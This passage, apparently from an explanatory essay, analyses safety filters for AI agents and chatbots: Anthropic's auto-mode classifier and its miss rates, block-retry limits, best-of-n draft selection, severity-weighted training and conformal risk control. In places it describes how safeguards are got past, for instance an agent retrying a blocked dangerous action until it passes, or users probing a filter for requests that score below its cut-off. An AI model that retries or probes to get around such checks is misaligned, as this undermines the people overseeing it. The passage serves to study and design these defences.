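The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but lets through more dangerous actions. The miss rate of 17% is uncertain because it is based on only 52 real cases, and the data are compatible with rates from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes may or may not want it to overwrite the project's history. Whether such an action counts as harmful depends on what the user authorised, which cannot be determined from an estimate of the damage.

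When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user. If no user is present, the program stops. These rules make false blocks tolerable. If the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, an agent making 200 such calls would be blocked at least once 55% of the time, but three independent false blocks in a row would occur in only about one such task in 80,000.

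The limit also restricts how often an agent can try again after a correct block. If each attempt at a dangerous action has an independent 17% chance of getting through, there is a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. Without a limit, an agent that kept trying would eventually succeed.

An outside test gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich wrote 128 scenarios based on four maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. They varied how specific the instructions were, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. Across 253 actions, the system missed 81% of the dangerous ones and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones.

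The scenarios concentrated on vague instructions, where Anthropic's own tests had found most of the misses. Some of the misses in these scenarios may also be actions that the classifier never checked, such as edits to project files. The 81% miss rate therefore does not estimate the rate in ordinary work, but it shows that the rate can be very high on one kind of task even when the average is low. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

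### Choosing the least harmful answer

A developer can also apply a relative rule to language models. The model writes several drafts, a classifier scores each one for risk, and the filter shows the user the draft with the lowest score. As with any relative margin, at least one draft always passes, so the user always gets an answer.

Extra drafts help if harmful ones occur by chance. Suppose that on 99% of requests, each draft has an independent 10% chance of being harmful, and that on the remaining 1%, every draft is harmful. With one draft, about 10.9% of answers are harmful. With four drafts and a classifier that ranks them correctly, the share falls to about 1.01%. More drafts can't bring it below 1%, because 1% of requests have no harmless draft to choose. With a less accurate classifier, the gain would be smaller.

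In the next example, each score is the probability that a draft would help someone cause serious harm.

| Request | Scores of three drafts | Lowest score | Ceiling of 0.05 | Ceiling of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How vaccines work | 0.001, 0.004, 0.01 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Safe dose of a painkiller | 0.03, 0.06, 0.2 | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| How to make a poison | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |

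The relative rule allows an answer to the request for a poison because one set of instructions is less dangerous than the other two. Adding a ceiling on risk prevents this but also brings back refusals. With a ceiling of 0.02, the person asking about painkillers gets none of the three drafts.

The rule looks unreasonable here because it leaves refusal out of the comparison. If refusing counts as an option with a risk near zero, it is always the least harmful choice, even when the user asks about vaccines. A risk-ratio margin would also always lead to refusal. An additive margin of 0.05 would pass every draft with a risk of up to about 0.05, as a fixed ceiling does. For most chatbot requests, it therefore makes no practical difference whether the filter uses a ceiling or an additive margin.

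The two rules can give different results when refusing is dangerous. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product. A refusal might carry a 10% risk of serious harm, and the best draft 3%. An absolute ceiling of 2% blocks the draft and leaves the parent with the riskier refusal, whereas a relative rule allows the draft.

Picking the draft with the lowest score also favours vague answers, because a draft with no information is hard to misuse. A developer who wants useful answers could instead pick the most helpful draft that scores below the ceiling.

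### Training for the most helpful safe answer

A developer can train the model to write better drafts instead of choosing among finished ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI replaced training that taught models either to comply or to refuse. The new training rewards helpful answers and penalises unsafe ones in proportion to their severity. It also rewards indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal.

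Suppose a user asks how to open a lock without its key. Detailed instructions have a helpfulness of 1 and a severity of 0.8. A general explanation with advice to call a locksmith has a helpfulness of 0.6 and a severity of 0.1, and a refusal scores zero on both. If the reward is helpfulness minus twice the severity, the three answers earn −0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the model learns to give the general explanation. If every answer with any potential for harm instead lost 2 points regardless of severity, the general explanation would earn −1.4, and the model would learn to refuse.

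OpenAI tested the method in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5, which it trained this way, with the earlier model o3. The new models refused outright less often and gave more partial answers that left out the dangerous details. They were safer on questions that could serve good or bad purposes, and their remaining failures were less severe. Human and automated graders consistently preferred their answers. The controlled experiments are better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

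A penalty that grows with severity should make failures less severe. When a refusal-trained model misjudges a user's intention, it may give the full dangerous answer, because it has learned to decide only whether to help. Training a model on the content of its answers encourages it to leave out the worst details even when the request seems innocent.

Like the airliner system that picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost, this training weighs harm against usefulness and has no threshold. With the reward above, an answer with a severity of 0.45 still earns more than a refusal if its helpfulness is 1. If the developer considers that much harm unacceptable for any purpose, the model also needs a ceiling on severity. Training also only changes how the model tends to behave, whereas a separate filter can block an individual answer.

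*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the ceiling that separates the requests a model answers from those it refuses, but makes the refusals more useful. The method adjusts the model's internal numbers as the model writes, so that its refusals include an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Setting the cut-off from data

Conformal risk control sets a cut-off that keeps the average rate of harm below a chosen limit, even if the scores are badly calibrated. It extends conformal prediction, which some of the filters for uncertain perception use. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate mobile phone apps.

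The designer first collects n example actions, scores them and labels each as harmful or harmless. For any cut-off, the designer can then count the harmful examples that would pass. The method picks the highest cut-off at which

(number of harmful examples passed + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted rate. With 999 examples and α = 0.01, at most nine harmful examples may pass, so the designer sets the cut-off just below the score of the tenth.

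The added 1 accounts for the next action, which nobody has labelled yet. If the designer knew its label, they could add it to the 999 examples and choose a cut-off that passes at most ten harmful actions among the 1,000. If the new action is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the chance that it is one of those ten is at most 1%. Because the new action might be harmful, the designer allows only nine harmful actions to pass among the 999 examples. The resulting cut-off is never higher than the one chosen with the label, so the guarantee still holds.

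The limit holds even if the scores are inaccurate. If the classifier is poor, harmful examples will have low scores too, and the cut-off has to be so low that it blocks many harmless actions, which reduces availability.

The limit α applies to harmful actions that pass the filter as a share of all proposed actions, including blocked ones. If α is 0.01 and the filter passes only a tenth of proposed actions, up to 10% of the actions that run could be harmful.

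The limit also has no effect if it is higher than the rate of harm without a filter. When 0.1% of requests are harmful, a filter that passes everything already satisfies α = 0.01. α would have to be 0.00005 to match the filter that misses 50 harmful requests in a million. Because of the added 1, the designer would then need at least 19,999 labelled examples, and with exactly that many, the cut-off would have to block every harmful example.

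The method can take severity into account. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) explains that the method can control the average of any loss that has a maximum and doesn't increase as the rule gets stricter. A designer could assign a minor privacy breach a loss of 0.1 and a deleted database a loss of 1. The method also needs a setting strict enough to meet the limit, which for a filter can be blocking everything.

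An average can still hide the errors that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice. Suppose the tool call has ten fields. Nine are each wrong in 0.5% of calls, but the recipient's account is wrong in 5%. The average error rate across the fields is 0.95%, which meets a limit of 1% even though one payment in 20 goes to the wrong account. The paper therefore gives each type of field its own limit and cut-off.

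#### When users adapt

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as the condition that the examples and the new case would be equally likely in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this condition. When it holds, nobody could tell from the data alone which action was the new one.

This condition fails when users try to get past a filter. The designer collects the examples before setting the cut-off, and these users then look for requests that score below it. They also share what works, so the miss rate can rise after release.

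Agents can break the condition without bad intent. As with the perception filters, blocking an action changes what the agent does next, and one early mistake can affect every later step of a run. *CORA* recommends keeping all the actions from one run together when dividing the data, which reduces the problem caused by early mistakes but not the one caused by blocking.

If conditions change, a designer can restore the guarantee by collecting examples under the new conditions and resetting the cut-off. The guarantee then holds as long as conditions stay the same. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* claims a guarantee only for exchangeable data or after such an update. When conditions have changed but the cut-off has not, the paper reports only whether the observed error rate stayed within the limit.

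When people adapt deliberately, even a recent update may already be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues' figures from paid testers address that case more directly, because the testers could see how the filter responded and change their approach. But the tests count only the failures the testers found in the time they had, and do not establish an upper limit on the harm others could cause.
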